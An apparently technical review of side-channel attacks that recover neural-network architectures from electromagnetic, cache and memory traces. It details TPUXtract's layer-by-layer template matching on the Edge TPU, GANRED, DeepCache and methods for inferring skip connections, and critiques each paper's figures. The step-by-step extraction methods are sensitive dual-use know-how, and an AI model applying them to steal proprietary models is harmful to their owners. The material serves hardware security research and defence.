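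The test used 260 other architectures, including convolutional networks, LSTMs (a type of recurrent network) and transformers, on five consumer graphics cards from two generations. Overall, the model labelled 97.6% of readings correctly and got 94.0% of the settings right. Its estimates of settings were least accurate for LSTM layers, at 78.3%, and fully connected layers, at 84.2%. Xiao and colleagues attribute both lower figures to short operations.

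The edit-distance error is less flattering than the 97.6%:

| Network family | Edit-distance error |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.046 |
| VGG | 0.079 |
| BERT (a transformer for text) | 0.093 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.15 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.20 |
| Average over the test set | 0.14 |

An error of 0.14 is about one mistake for every seven layers. ResNet-101 has more than 300 layers if each normalisation, ReLU and Add counts as one, so an error of 0.20 means over 60 mistakes. This is still much better than the method of Maia and colleagues, which averaged an error of 0.49 when Xiao and colleagues retrained it on the same radio signals. But it is far from the near-perfect sequences that Gao and colleagues obtained from the energy meter, and an attacker who wanted to extract weights would have to correct many errors first.

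### Distance and walls

Walls made little difference. Xiao and colleagues tested one of the graphics cards with 100 unseen networks, and placed the receiver on the other side of three kinds of wall:

| Condition | Readings labelled correctly | Settings correct |
|---|---|---|
| No wall | 97.1% | 88.4% |
| Glass | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Wood | 96.0% | 87.7% |
| Concrete | 96.1% | 85.7% |

Distance matters much more. At 5 metres, the model labelled about 87% of readings correctly and got 81.7% of the settings right. At 7 metres, it labelled only 42.3% of readings correctly. Xiao and colleagues give the working distance as 6 metres, and report that a preliminary trial with a larger, dish-shaped antenna worked from more than 10 metres.

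Readings taken near the distance limit probably don't allow full extraction. At 5 metres, about one reading in eight is mislabelled. At close range the rate falls to about one in forty, but the sequence for a deep network still contains dozens of mistakes.

### What the reconstructions are good for

Xiao and colleagues trained the reconstructed versions of VGG, AlexNet, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 on small colour photographs, and each came within a percentage point of the original network's accuracy. The recovered layer sequences for the ResNets contained many mistakes, so similar accuracy is weak evidence that the architectures were recovered correctly.

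They also built adversarial images against each reconstruction and tried them on the original. On the same photographs, these images succeeded 44% to 64% of the time, on average about 23 percentage points more often than images built against a mixture of standard networks. Most of that advantage seems to come from identifying the right family of network. Images built against the reconstruction of ResNet-101 fooled the original 56% of the time, the same rate as images built against an ordinary ResNet-34. For a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, images built against the reconstruction succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 20% for the best convolutional substitute.

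## Testing one layer at a time on an identical device

Gao, Xiao and their colleagues trained their models before they saw the target's trace, so they had to choose in advance which networks to prepare for. Kurian and colleagues argue that no one can prepare for enough networks. Their attack, TPUXtract, records the target's trace before testing candidates one layer at a time. Its results are among the best in this literature, but their argument against training in advance is weaker, because they count many combinations of earlier layers separately even though these should leave almost the same trace.

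### The case against training in advance

Two pooling layers with identical settings left different traces because one followed a convolution with 8 filters and the other a convolution with 32. The effect extends beyond the next layer. If two networks each have a convolution, an average-pooling layer and another convolution, and differ only in the first layer, their pooling layers receive and output feature maps of different sizes. The last convolutions therefore leave different traces even though their settings are the same.

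A recogniser for layer m needs n^m classes, where n is the number of settings per layer. Kurian and colleagues count 25 million classes for the second layer, so the third would need 125 billion.

They say that earlier attacks avoided the problem only by considering few settings, and suggest, without testing it, that ignoring the previous layers may explain some of those attacks' errors. The pooling example does show that an attacker can't identify a layer's settings from its own part of the trace without also knowing the layer's input.

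### Matching the next layer

The target in their experiments is the Edge TPU on a commercial development board. Google doesn't publish the chip's internal design, its instructions or the workings of its compiler, and the attack doesn't need them. The attacker records the chip's electromagnetic emission once while it runs the unknown network on an input of known size, and never has to see the network's answer. The search then runs as follows:

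1. The attacker discards the beginning of the trace, where the chip converts the input to 8-bit numbers.
2. The attacker builds a one-layer network for every setting in the grid, runs each on the same kind of device and records it. These recordings are the templates.
3. A program compares every template with the target's trace and picks the closest match.
4. The attacker fixes that layer and builds two-layer networks, all with the same first layer and each with a different second one.
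5. The process repeats until too little of the trace remains to hold another layer.

The attacker places each candidate for the second layer behind the recovered first layer, so the candidate receives a feature map of the right size. The attacker never has to consider two layers at once, so a network of L layers with n candidates per layer takes n × L templates instead of n^L. For the deepest network tested, with 242 layers, that is about 1.3 million templates, compared with about 10^905 possible networks.

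The comparison uses Pearson's correlation, which measures whether two signals rise and fall together:

r = Σ (a − mean of a)(b − mean of b) / √( Σ (a − mean of a)² × Σ (b − mean of b)² )

A value of 1 means that the two have exactly the same shape, even if one is stronger, so a small change in signal strength between recordings doesn't affect the match. The program also slides each template along the trace one reading at a time, because the attacker doesn't know exactly where the layer starts.

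Suppose a stretch of the target's trace reads 3, 2, 4, 6, 4, 1, and the attacker has two templates, each four readings long:

| Template | Starting at reading 1 | Starting at reading 2 | Starting at reading 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 2 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1, 3, 3, 1 | −0.51 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The largest number in the table is for the first template at the second reading, so the layer has that template's settings and starts at that reading. Matching therefore also cuts the trace into layers, a step for which Gao and colleagues needed a separate trained model.

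Kurian and colleagues illustrate this with MobileNet V1, a network designed for phones. The best match for the first layer correctly identified it as a convolution with 8 filters, each 3 wide, and a stride of 2. With that layer fixed, the best match for the second was a depthwise layer, also 3 wide, starting 72 readings after the first one ended. Their set-up takes 1.25 billion readings per second, over a million times the rate of the energy meter Gao and colleagues used, so a typical layer gets 6,000 to 10,000 readings even though it lasts only 5 to 8 microseconds.

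### Eighteen networks and one confusing score

Kurian and colleagues tested the method on 18 publicly available Edge TPU networks with 28 to 242 layers, including some that classify images, detect objects in them or estimate a person's posture. The average accuracy was 99.91%.

The paper also reports an error rate for each network. Its 0.324 for MobileNet V2 is a percentage of hyperparameters. The method made one mistake in a network with 308 hyperparameters, and 1/308 is 0.00324, or 0.324%. Under the paper's definition of edit-distance error, 0.324 would mean about one mistake in every three layers. Hu and colleagues' 0.040 for ResNet34 is a fraction of layers, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

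The remaining errors can be worked out approximately from the published percentages:

| Network | Layers | Reported error (%) | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75 | 0.584 | probably 2 in about 342 settings |
| MobileNet V2 | 63 | 0.324 | 1 in 308 settings |
| EfficientNet for the Edge TPU, small version | 63 | 0.317 | probably 1 in about 315 settings |
| U-Net with MobileNet V2 | 79 | 0.294 | probably 1 in about 340 settings |
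| The other 14 | 28–242 | 0 | none |

The method recovered 14 of 18 networks (78%) by exact match, the strictest of the usual scores. That is very good for networks this deep, though much less striking than 99.91%.

Fully connected layers seem to cause most of the errors. Only four of the 18 networks have such layers, and three of those four had an error, compared with one of the other 14. In MobileNet V2, the method estimated 963 nodes for a fully connected layer that has 965. A likely reason is that the chip computes many nodes at once. Kurian and colleagues find its speed consistent with a 64 × 64 grid of multipliers. If it handles 64 nodes at a time, both widths take 16 batches and differ only in the last, which has three nodes for 963 and five for 965.

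For networks with branches, Kurian and colleagues assumed that the attacker had correctly guessed which earlier layers feed each Add or concatenation layer, so the exact matches don't show that the method can recover those connections. The printed grid also lacks filters that two of the networks use. It has no filters 1 position wide, although nearly half the layers of MobileNet V1 are 1 × 1 convolutions, and no filters of unequal height and width, although Inception V3 uses 1 × 7 and 7 × 1 filters. The method still scored 100% on both networks, so Kurian and colleagues presumably added these filters to the grid, but they don't list the additions. If they chose them by looking at the target's true settings, the test was easier than an attack on an unknown network would be.

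The method also recovers the network as the chip runs it, which may differ from what the designer wrote. MobileNet V3 uses an activation function that the Edge TPU doesn't support, and the version the researchers attacked appears to replace it with a simpler one. They scored the recovered network against that version.

### Three hours per layer

Each layer takes about three hours. Recording the templates takes 2.75 hours and the comparison takes the rest. Recording takes about 1.8 seconds per template, and most of that time is presumably spent building each candidate network and loading it onto the chip.

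| Network | Layers | Time at 3 hours per layer |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet V1 | 28 | 3.5 days |
| ResNet-50 | 75 | 9.4 days |
| EfficientDet-Lite0 | 242 | 30 days |

In Dark Reading's news report *With 'TPUXtract,' Attackers Can Steal Orgs' AI Models*, Kurian says that the team could recreate a network completely "within a day". At the paper's rate, the smallest of the 18 networks would take three and a half days, and all 18, with 1,562 layers in total, would take 195 days. The report also gives the number of candidates in a whole-network search as N raised to K, for N layers with K settings each, but the correct number is K raised to N.

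Kurian and colleagues propose to save time by trying likely settings first, and the others only if no template matches well. A pooling layer, for example, is never the first layer of a network and seldom follows another pooling layer. If the target alternates between ordinary and depthwise convolutions, the program could try the expected type first. Leaving fully connected layers until last would save the most time, because they account for 5,000 of the 5,528 settings. Recording the other 528 templates would take about 16 minutes. Like trained recognisers, these shortcuts rely on designers' habits, but if the program still tries the remaining settings, a wrong expectation only makes the search slower.

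Mohammadi and colleagues describe a weight-extraction attack on a small graphics processor that needed about 15 million recordings over ten days and assumed that the attacker already knew the architecture. Recovering the architecture of a typical network in Kurian and colleagues' test would take about as long.

### What the attacker must have

The method makes the strong assumption that the attacker can run networks of their own choice on the same set-up as the target. According to *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models*, an announcement from the researchers' university, NC State, the attacker has to know which device the target runs on, have access to it while it is working, and own another device with the same specifications.

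An identical device is easier to get for some chips than for others. Anyone can buy an Edge TPU on a development board, so an attacker who gets hold of a product containing one can practise on another. If a company designs its own accelerator and sells it only inside locked products, the attacker has nothing to practise on. A trained recogniser also needs traces from a similar device, but the attacker can collect them before getting access to the target. With layer-by-layer testing, the templates after the first layer depend on the target's own trace, so the attacker needs the second device throughout the attack.

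The experimental conditions were easier than those of most real attacks. Kurian and colleagues describe a single board, on which they could replace the unknown network with a known one, and report no test with templates from a different unit. They removed the chip's cooling parts to get the probe closer and programmed the board to signal the start of each run. An attacker with a sealed product would have to work without that signal or find a substitute in the trace.

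### An earlier method that adjusts a whole network

*A Survey on Side-Channel-based Reverse Engineering Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, by Liu, Zuzak and colleagues, describes GANRED, an earlier attack from the same group that also tests candidates during the attack. GANRED uses the timing of a shared cache. The attacker records the pattern that the target leaves in the cache, then builds another network and adjusts it until it leaves the same pattern. The attack measures the difference between the two traces by root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared gap between them.

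GANRED is named after generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces imitations and another learns to detect them. In GANRED, the attacker's network is the imitator, but the error formula replaces the detector, so nothing needs training in advance. GANRED recovered the exact structures of AlexNet and the 11-, 16- and 19-layer versions of VGG. All four are plain chains of layers, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work on the branching networks that make up most of Kurian and colleagues' test.

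If the attacker changed every layer at once, the search would again cover all n^L candidates. But a trace runs in time order, so if the attacker's trace first differs from the target's at the fifth layer, the attacker can keep the first four layers. Settling the layers from front to back takes a number of trials proportional to the network's depth. GANRED and TPUXtract both avoid the full search this way, and both need a machine like the target's. Such a machine is easier to get for GANRED if a cloud provider rents out many identical ones.

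### Shapes instead of histories

Both attacks show that an attacker can avoid the multiplication by working forwards. A recogniser trained in advance may not face it either. Kurian and colleagues count a separate class for every combination of earlier layers, but an earlier layer affects a later one mainly through the feature map that reaches it. If two different sequences of earlier layers both produce a 56 × 56 × 128 feature map, the next layer does the same amount of work after either one. The recogniser then needs to cover every combination of feature-map shape and layer setting, and the number of shapes does not multiply with depth.

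We can check this with the paper's grid, although the paper doesn't make the calculation. For an input image 224 pixels square with three channels, the 432 settings for a first convolution produce only 99 different output shapes, because there are nine filter counts and the strides, paddings and kernel sizes give only 11 different widths. Depthwise and pooling layers give the same 11 widths with three channels, which adds 11 shapes. Fully connected layers add 1,000, one for each number of nodes.

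The 5,528 possible first layers produce 1,110 shapes. Convolution, depthwise and pooling layers produce 110 of these, and any of the 5,528 layers can come next, which gives 110 × 5,528 ≈ 608,000 combinations. Fully connected layers produce the other 1,000 shapes, and only the 5,000 fully connected layers can come next, which adds 1,000 × 5,000 = 5 million. The total is 5.6 million, compared with 5,528² ≈ 30.6 million histories. If the network does not start with a fully connected layer, as in convolutional networks, only the 608,000 remain, about one fiftieth of the number of histories.

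The difference grows with every layer, because the number of shapes has a ceiling. Feature maps in this grid can be 1 to 224 wide and have 3 channels or one of nine filter counts, which makes 224 × 10 = 2,240 shapes. The totals for a network of any depth are:

| | Shapes | Settings that can follow | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature maps | 2,240 | 5,528 | 12.4 million |
| Outputs of fully connected layers | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5.0 million |
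| Total | 3,240 | | 17.4 million |

An attacker who covered all 17.4 million could handle networks of any depth, and that total is smaller than Kurian and colleagues' count for the second layer alone.

Recording every template on one device, at 1.8 seconds each, would still take about a year. TPUXtract could work through more than 3,000 layers in that time, or about 40 networks of typical depth, so recording everything in advance would be worthwhile only for an attacker with many targets.

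In practice a recogniser doesn't need an example of every combination, because it can learn how the signal varies with the shape. Gao and colleagues' method does this by predicting each layer's amount of work. Trained on far fewer architectures than there are possible histories, it still got nearly all the filter counts right in other networks of up to 152 layers. This doesn't show that training in advance would work on Kurian and colleagues' full grid, because Gao and colleagues used a much shorter list of settings and their test networks resembled the training ones. But if the difficulty multiplied with depth, as the n^m formula implies, the method should have failed even on the short list.

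Storage wouldn't be an obstacle. The 17.4 million recordings, at 8,000 one-byte readings each, would fill about 140 gigabytes, and an attacker could keep much less. DeepCache, an attack on compiled networks that Mohammadi and colleagues describe, turns each layer's cache trace into a list of numbers and looks up the closest match in a reference database. If each list took 100 bytes, 17.4 million of them would fit in under 2 gigabytes.

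### A shortest path through the shapes

Once the attacker has a score for every combination of shape and setting, recovering the whole network becomes a shortest-path problem on a graph. The nodes are feature-map shapes, and the edges are layer settings. Each edge runs from a layer's input shape to its output shape, and its length is the mismatch between the template for that layer and the corresponding part of the target's trace. The best architecture is the path from the input image to the network's output with the smallest total mismatch.

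The search works forwards. For every layer k and every shape s′ that could come out of it, the program keeps one number:

best(k, s′) = the smallest value of best(k − 1, s) + mismatch(k, s, h)

where s is the shape that layer k receives, h is its setting, and the program considers every pair of s and h that produces s′. It keeps only the cheapest way of reaching each shape. Whatever comes later costs the same from that shape, so a more expensive way of reaching it can never be part of the best route.

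In a small example, the input is 32 × 32 and the first layer has three plausible settings. The mismatches are invented:

| First layer | Shape it passes on | Mismatch of first layer | Best mismatch for second layer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 filters, 3 wide | 32 × 32 × 32 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 64 filters, 3 wide | 32 × 32 × 64 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| 64 filters, 5 wide | 32 × 32 × 64 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

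The program drops the third row before testing the second layer, because the second row gives the same shape with a closer match. That leaves two candidates, and testing the second layer shows that 64 filters is correct, although 32 matched the first layer slightly better.

On the Edge TPU grid, each layer takes at most 17.4 million comparisons, so 16 layers take about 280 million. Listing every 16-layer network would take about 8 × 10^59. The calculation assumes that the attacker knows where each layer starts. If not, the program can record its position in the trace along with the shape. This adds work, but the numbers of options for each layer still don't multiply together.

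TPUXtract keeps only the best-matching configuration for each layer and never revisits that choice. In the example, it would settle on 32 filters. This greedy search needs far fewer templates, 5,528 per layer, and the signal is detailed enough that the best match is nearly always right. For the other cases, Kurian and colleagues suggest trying another guess for the previous layer if the correlation drops too low. The poor match of 0.30 in the example would trigger that step.

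The same reasoning would also speed up their attack. MobileNet V1 has 28 layers but only 11 different input shapes, because designers repeat blocks. If only shape matters, the attacker could record templates once per shape and reuse them, which would cut the time from 84 hours to about 37. The NC State team describes something close to this for the first layer, where it compares any new target with 5,000 signatures it has already collected. The first layer's input is the image itself, so there are no earlier layers to reproduce.

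### Evidence in the paper itself

Kurian and colleagues report that a wrong setting in one layer doesn't affect their predictions for later layers, which supports the shape argument. If a layer's trace depended on all the layers before it, one mistake would make every later template unreliable. In weight extraction, by contrast, Mohammadi and colleagues note that small mistakes in early weights distort the results for deeper layers.

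By the shape argument, a mistake should be harmless if it leaves the next layer's input the same shape. With the padding that keeps the width unchanged, a convolution's output shape depends only on its stride and number of filters, so mistaking a filter 3 wide for one 5 wide, or ReLU for its capped variant ReLU6, should do no harm. Mistaking 8 filters for 32 changes the next layer's trace a great deal, as the pooling example shows. Their finding therefore probably holds for small mistakes like the ones they saw, but not for all mistakes. The one mistake they describe in detail, the 963 nodes, is weak evidence because a fully connected layer usually has few or no layers after it.

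A more direct test comes from their work on networks with branches. They compared two networks that differed only in which earlier layer fed an Add layer. The layer after the Add received an input of the same shape in both networks and left the same pattern.

The chip's design is consistent with this. *No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on protecting the weights, explains that the Edge TPU can't follow if/else instructions and that the compiler fixes the size of every block of weights in advance. The numbers a layer receives therefore can't change the path the chip takes through it. They do change the strength of the emission slightly, which weight-extraction attacks rely on, but the templates evidently match well enough without the target's weights.

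### Where shape is not enough

Fully connected layers weaken the argument because each possible number of nodes is a separate shape. They account for 5 million of the 17.4 million combinations, and their share of the count grows with the square of the widest layer allowed. Raising the limit from 1,000 nodes to the 4,096 that VGG-16 needs would bring the total to about 131 million. Layers of neighbouring widths also produce almost identical traces, so allowing more widths makes mistakes like the one in MobileNet V2 more likely. The higher limit would also affect TPUXtract, which would need more than 20,000 templates per layer.

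Overlapping execution is a more basic problem, because some accelerators start loading the next layer before they finish the current one, and the end of one layer's trace then depends on the settings of both. A recogniser would need traces of every combination of shape, setting and next setting, up to about 96 billion on this grid. That number doesn't grow with depth, but it is too many to record. TPUXtract would also do worse, because its templates stop at the candidate layer and leave out the one that follows. The 72-reading gap between the first two layers of MobileNet V1 suggests that the Edge TPU largely finishes one layer before it starts the next, so TPUXtract's results don't show how the method would do on other chips.

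The best argument for Kurian and colleagues' approach is that an attacker facing an undocumented chip can't know in advance that only the shape matters. Their templates already include any other influence of the earlier layers, because every template runs after the recovered layers. One such influence could be memory. According to Coral's *Edge TPU Compiler* documentation, the Edge TPU has roughly 8 MB of on-chip memory for a network's weights. If the early layers fill it, a later layer's weights have to be loaded from off the chip, and its trace could differ from that of the same layer in a smaller network. A recogniser indexed by shape alone would miss this difference, although adding the total size of the earlier weights to the index would fix this.

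If the compiler instead divides the memory according to the needs of the whole network, the layers that the attacker hasn't recovered yet would matter too, and TPUXtract's templates would be wrong as well. But TPUXtract recovered every setting of Inception V3, which has about 24 million weights, three times what the chip can hold at one byte per weight. Either the effect is small on this chip, or the compiler allocates memory in layer order.

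## Skip connections and merged layers

Most of the methods so far treat a network as a list of layers, one after another. Skip connections don't fit this description because they link layers that are not neighbours in the list. When Kurian and colleagues tested layer-by-layer matching, they assumed that the attacker had already guessed how the layers connect. That assumption affects 17 of their 18 networks, since only MobileNet V1 is a plain chain. Compilers also merge several layers into one operation, so the operations in the trace no longer correspond to the layers the designer wrote.

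### Following a feature map through memory

An attacker who can see memory addresses can read the connections from the trace, because each stored feature map has its own place in memory. Here is a small block with a skip connection, with letters for the regions of memory:

| Operation | Reads from | Writes to |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | A | B |
| Convolution 2 | B | C |
| Add | A and C | D |

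Convolution 1 has already read region A, so when the Add operation reads it again, the attacker knows that a skip connection runs from the block's input past both convolutions.

The 2018 accelerator attack recovered SqueezeNet's connections in this way. Each block of SqueezeNet starts with a narrow convolution whose output feeds two others. The chip runs the three in sequence, but the two later convolutions both read what the narrow one wrote. The network also has three skip connections between blocks, and each shows up as an extra read of an older feature map. The researchers assumed that the accelerator stores both of the feature maps being merged in main memory and adds them in a separate step, as the Caffe and TensorFlow frameworks do. If a chip kept one of them in internal memory, an observer outside the chip would miss that read.

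Traffic volume alone doesn't show which layers an Add combines, because an Add reads two feature maps and writes one of the same size whichever earlier layers supplied them. Hu and colleagues say that an attacker who has only running times and traffic volumes can reconstruct plain chains of layers, but needs addresses for more complex networks. On random networks with skip connections, their error rates barely rose without addresses, but those rates count only the layers in the sequence. A reconstruction of ResNet34 that put every layer, including each Add, in the right place would have an error rate of 0 even if the attacker didn't know what each Add combines.

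Attacks that detect which code is running have the same limitation. *Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes a cache attack that monitors TensorFlow functions that the program calls once for each layer of a given type. Merges have their own function, so the attacker learns how many there are and where they come in the sequence. But the same function runs whichever layers are merged, so the calls don't reveal where a skip connection starts. The paper conjectures that attacks on instructions have a general limit, and that obtaining a network's parameters amounts to reading the target's memory. The source of a skip connection is also information about data, not code.

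*DNN Latency Sequencing* (Park, Kong and colleagues, 2026) recorded the running code in much finer detail, for networks inside an Intel SGX enclave, a protected area of memory that even the operating system can't read. The attacker controls the operating system and interrupts the program after almost every instruction to time that instruction. The method uses these times to infer which functions the program ran and which blocks of code within them. It recovered randomly generated architectures with 97.3%, 96.4% and 93.6% accuracy for three software libraries. But an Add runs much the same code whichever feature map it reads, so even this record probably wouldn't reveal where a skip connection starts.

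### Timing a join and matching sizes

Yan and colleagues also had no feature-map addresses, only the times of matrix multiplications on a shared processor. Between two multiplications, the program finishes processing one layer's output and prepares the next layer's input, which takes time that grows in proportion to their combined size. An Add takes extra time, so a gap between multiplications that is too long for the sizes of that output and input indicates a join.

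The sizes can then identify the source, because an Add can only combine feature maps of the same shape. ResNet-50's first module runs four convolutions in this order:

| Convolution | Output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 56 × 56 × 256 |
| 2 | 56 × 56 × 64 |
| 3 | 56 × 56 × 64 |
| 4 | 56 × 56 × 256 |

The gap after convolution 4 was much longer than expected, so a join follows it. Only convolution 1 has an output of the same size, so the skip connection starts there. That output has 256 channels, so a filter reading it would need at least 256 weights. Each filter in convolution 2 has only 64, so convolution 2 must take its input from before the module. These inferences match the real design.

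The method fails in the third and fourth modules, where the feature maps are smaller and the extra time doesn't stand out. The Add in the first module handles 56 × 56 × 256 ≈ 803,000 numbers, eight times the 7 × 7 × 2,048 ≈ 100,000 handled in the fourth.

Size matching can also leave several answers when the attacker knows exactly where the joins are. In ResNet-18's first stage, four convolutions in a row all have 56 × 56 × 64 outputs, and so does the pooling layer before them. An Add follows the second convolution and another follows the fourth:

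- The first Add combines the output of convolution 2 with that of the pooling layer or convolution 1, which gives 2 possibilities.
- The second Add combines the output of convolution 4 with that of the pooling layer, convolution 1, 2 or 3, or the first Add, which gives 5.

That makes 10 possible wirings, all of which fit the sizes. An attacker who knows that each skip connection in a ResNet passes over one block would pick the right one immediately, but this knowledge comes from published designs, not the trace.

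### Switching off one layer at a time

On the Edge TPU, Add and concatenation layers each leave a distinctive pattern in the electromagnetic trace. Kurian and colleagues found that these patterns stay the same from network to network, so their program stores them instead of recording new templates. One of the two inputs is easy to find because it comes from the layer that ran just before.

It is hard to tell from a trace which earlier layer supplies the second input to an Add. When this input came from layer 1 in one test network and layer 3 in another, the traces showed no clear difference. The probe picks up the strength and rhythm of the chip's activity, which hardly depend on where the data was stored. The magnetic signal that Maia and colleagues recorded has the same limitation, which is why extra layers with discarded outputs ruined their reconstruction.

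Kurian and colleagues propose to find the missing input by changing the network. If both inputs to an Add are all zeros, the chip's activity drops and the Add's signal gets weaker. In their example, the known input is layer 4:

1. Set the weights and biases of layer 4 to zero.
2. Do the same to one of the earlier layers and record the trace.
3. Restore that layer and repeat with another.

The signal was weakest with layer 1 switched off, so layer 1 was the second input to the Add. Each Add needs at most one test per earlier layer, so the number of tests doesn't multiply across the network.

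The order of the tests may matter, though. Suppose the second input is really layer 3 and the layers have no biases. Setting layer 1 to zero would make layers 2 and 3 output zeros, so the Add's signal would drop even though layer 1 doesn't feed it directly. Kurian and colleagues started with layer 1, but an attacker could avoid this problem by testing from the latest layer backward and stopping at the first drop.

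The test doesn't work for concatenation layers, which place two feature maps side by side without doing arithmetic on them. Switching off a concatenation layer's inputs made no visible difference to the trace. Of the 18 networks evaluated, 13 contain concatenation layers.

Changing the target also requires much more of an attacker than listening to it. Kurian and colleagues mention two ways to change it, carefully chosen inputs and deliberately induced hardware faults, but leave both outside the scope of the paper. They suggest that an attacker can otherwise guess the connections from knowledge of common designs. Their claim to have the first attack on networks that aren't plain chains is too broad, because Yan and colleagues had already recovered the connections in ResNet-50's first module, and the 2018 attack had worked out SqueezeNet's from memory addresses.

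### What a compiler merges

Many frameworks run one layer at a time. *BarraCUDA* (2023) describes an attack on the weights of networks on small Nvidia graphics processors. The framework running those networks launches a separate GPU function for each layer, so two convolutions appear as two distinct stretches of the electromagnetic trace.

A compiler such as TVM translates a whole network into a program for a particular chip and looks for layers to merge into one operation. Merging layers this way is called operator fusion. According to *SIRIUS* (2023), fusion reduces the time that the main processor and the accelerator spend coordinating and makes better use of memory bandwidth.

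A convolution with a 56 × 56 × 64 output produces about 200,000 numbers. If batch normalisation and ReLU follow as separate operations, each reads the feature map from memory and writes a new version. Including the convolution's own write, that makes three writes and two reads, or about a million numbers moved. A fused operation computes each number, normalises it and applies ReLU before writing it, so it moves about 200,000. An observer sees one operation instead of three, with a fifth of the traffic for this feature map.

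Batch normalisation can disappear completely. Once training has finished, it only subtracts a fixed average μ, divides by a fixed spread σ, multiplies by a learned number γ and adds another, β. For a convolution with one weight w and a bias b, the result is

γ(wx + b − μ)/σ + β = (γw/σ)·x + (γ(b − μ)/σ + β)

which is another convolution with a different weight and bias. If w = 2, b = 1, μ = 3, σ = 4, γ = 2 and β = 0.5, the two layers together compute x − 0.5. The compiler can work out the new weight of 1 and bias of −0.5 in advance, so the chip never runs a normalisation step.

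Fusion complicates every approach to narrowing the search. The shape equations rely on each layer storing its output, and a recogniser trained on separate layers has had no fused examples to learn from. In layer-by-layer matching, the templates stop at the candidate layer, so they can't include a merge with a layer the attacker hasn't recovered yet. Kurian and colleagues avoid the most common case by treating the activation function as a setting of the layer before it. Their attack recovered most of its test networks exactly, so any merging across layers apparently did little harm there.

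### Recovering the layers behind the merged operations

Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Layer Sequence Extraction of Optimized DNNs Using Side-Channel Information Leaks*, say that earlier learned attacks fail on networks that TVM has optimised. Their attack uses two models in sequence. The first is a recurrent network with attention, which lets it weigh distant parts of the trace. It learns from GPU traces how operations are fused within and between layers, and predicts how the operations are distributed over the trace. The second learns how operations and layers relate over time and predicts the layer sequence.

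Separating the steps makes sense because the same layer can end up in different merged operations. A ReLU might be merged with a convolution in one place and with an Add in another. A recogniser that goes directly from the trace to the layers has to learn both how the compiler merges layers and how designers arrange them. Sun and colleagues report that existing methods have trouble converging when trained on such traces, and they designed a new layer encoding to fix this. They also report better results than earlier attacks and say that theirs is the first to work on both convolutional and recurrent networks. Their attack outputs a layer sequence, so the connections between layers would still have to be recovered another way.

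In *DeepCache*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues treat a merged convolution and activation function as a single operator, without trying to separate them, and identify it by the pattern it leaves in the cache. They attack standalone programs that the compilers TVM and Glow produce for ordinary processors. These programs contain their own matrix code, so the attacker can't watch a shared library as Yan and colleagues did.

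The compiler's optimisations create the leak. A convolution with 128 input channels, 256 filters of width 3 and a 14 × 14 output needs 57.8 million multiplications in any order, but the compiler splits the channels into small groups so that the program reuses data while it is still cached. In the paper's example, it groups the inputs by 8 and the outputs by 32, and the program works through 8 × 14 × 2 = 224 blocks of output. An attacker who shares the cache sees a pattern that depends on the inner loops and repeats as the outer loops advance. The compiler usually chooses different loops for a convolution with other settings.

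The attacker checks many cache sets, which are groups of slots in the cache, over and over, and records a 1 or a 0 for each. This gives a large black-and-white image for each operator. Two learned models then process it:

- A feature extractor turns a piece of the image into a list of numbers, for example 128 of them. It learns by contrastive learning, which means that training pushes the lists from two recordings of the same operator together and those from different operators apart.
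- An anomaly detector counts how often the pattern repeats. It learns to compress the trace and rebuild it. Most of the trace lies inside the repeating pattern, so the model rebuilds that well and fails at the rare points where one repetition ends and the next begins.

The training of the feature extractor relies on a simple formula. Multiply two lists number by number and add up the products, and the result is larger the more alike they are. Suppose that a new recording scores 3 against operator A, 1 against B and 0 against C. The model turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

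e³ / (e³ + e¹ + e⁰) = 20.1 / 23.8 ≈ 0.84

so the model gives A a probability of 84%, and training raises this number if A is the true operator.

The attacker identifies an operator by finding the closest match in a database for the pattern and its number of repetitions. Liu and colleagues collected 372 operators from 30 common image networks and excluded their two targets, VGG16 and ResNet18, from the training data. They tried both the L1 cache and the last-level cache. The L1 cache is small and private to one processor core, so the attacker has to run on the same core as the target. All cores share the last-level cache, which makes it more realistic for an attack in the cloud.

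| Compiler and network | Operator types, L1 | Settings, L1 | Operator types, last-level | Settings, last-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TVM, ResNet18 | 95.2% | 96.2% | 95.2% | 92.6% |
| TVM, VGG16 | 88.2% | 89.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ResNet18 | 94.4% | 71.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, VGG16 | 81.3% | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |

The percentages for ResNet18 under TVM fit 20 correct operators out of 21. The network has 23 operators, and 22 correct out of 23 would be 95.7%, so the scoring apparently left a few out.

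The last-level cache is usually harder to attack, but here it gave better results because Glow's code is less efficient. In one convolution, a loop reads 128 bytes on each of 512 passes, enough to fill the 32-kilobyte L1 cache twice. Checking the cache once takes thousands of clock cycles, and by then the loop has used every set and the image is almost uniformly dark. The last-level cache is 12 megabytes, so the same code leaves a recognisable pattern there. Featureless traces caused 9 of the 12 L1 errors that Liu and colleagues examined. They note that the L1 attack would work better if Glow were better optimised.

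Liu and colleagues also argue that GANRED, the cache attack that rebuilds the target layer by layer, would fail on compiled programs because a compiler may treat the same convolution differently in different networks. Such differences would also be a problem for their own method, since its database comes from other networks. Their method's high scores suggest that a layer's own settings mostly determine its loops in these compilers, but they don't show that the same holds for unusual networks.

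The attack does not recover connections directly. The usual formula for the number of possible wirings, L × 2^(L−1), gives more than ten million each for VGG16 and ResNet18. Requiring connected operators to have matching sizes leaves 16 for VGG16 and 80 for ResNet18. For ResNet18, this reduces the uncertainty from about 26 bits to about 6.

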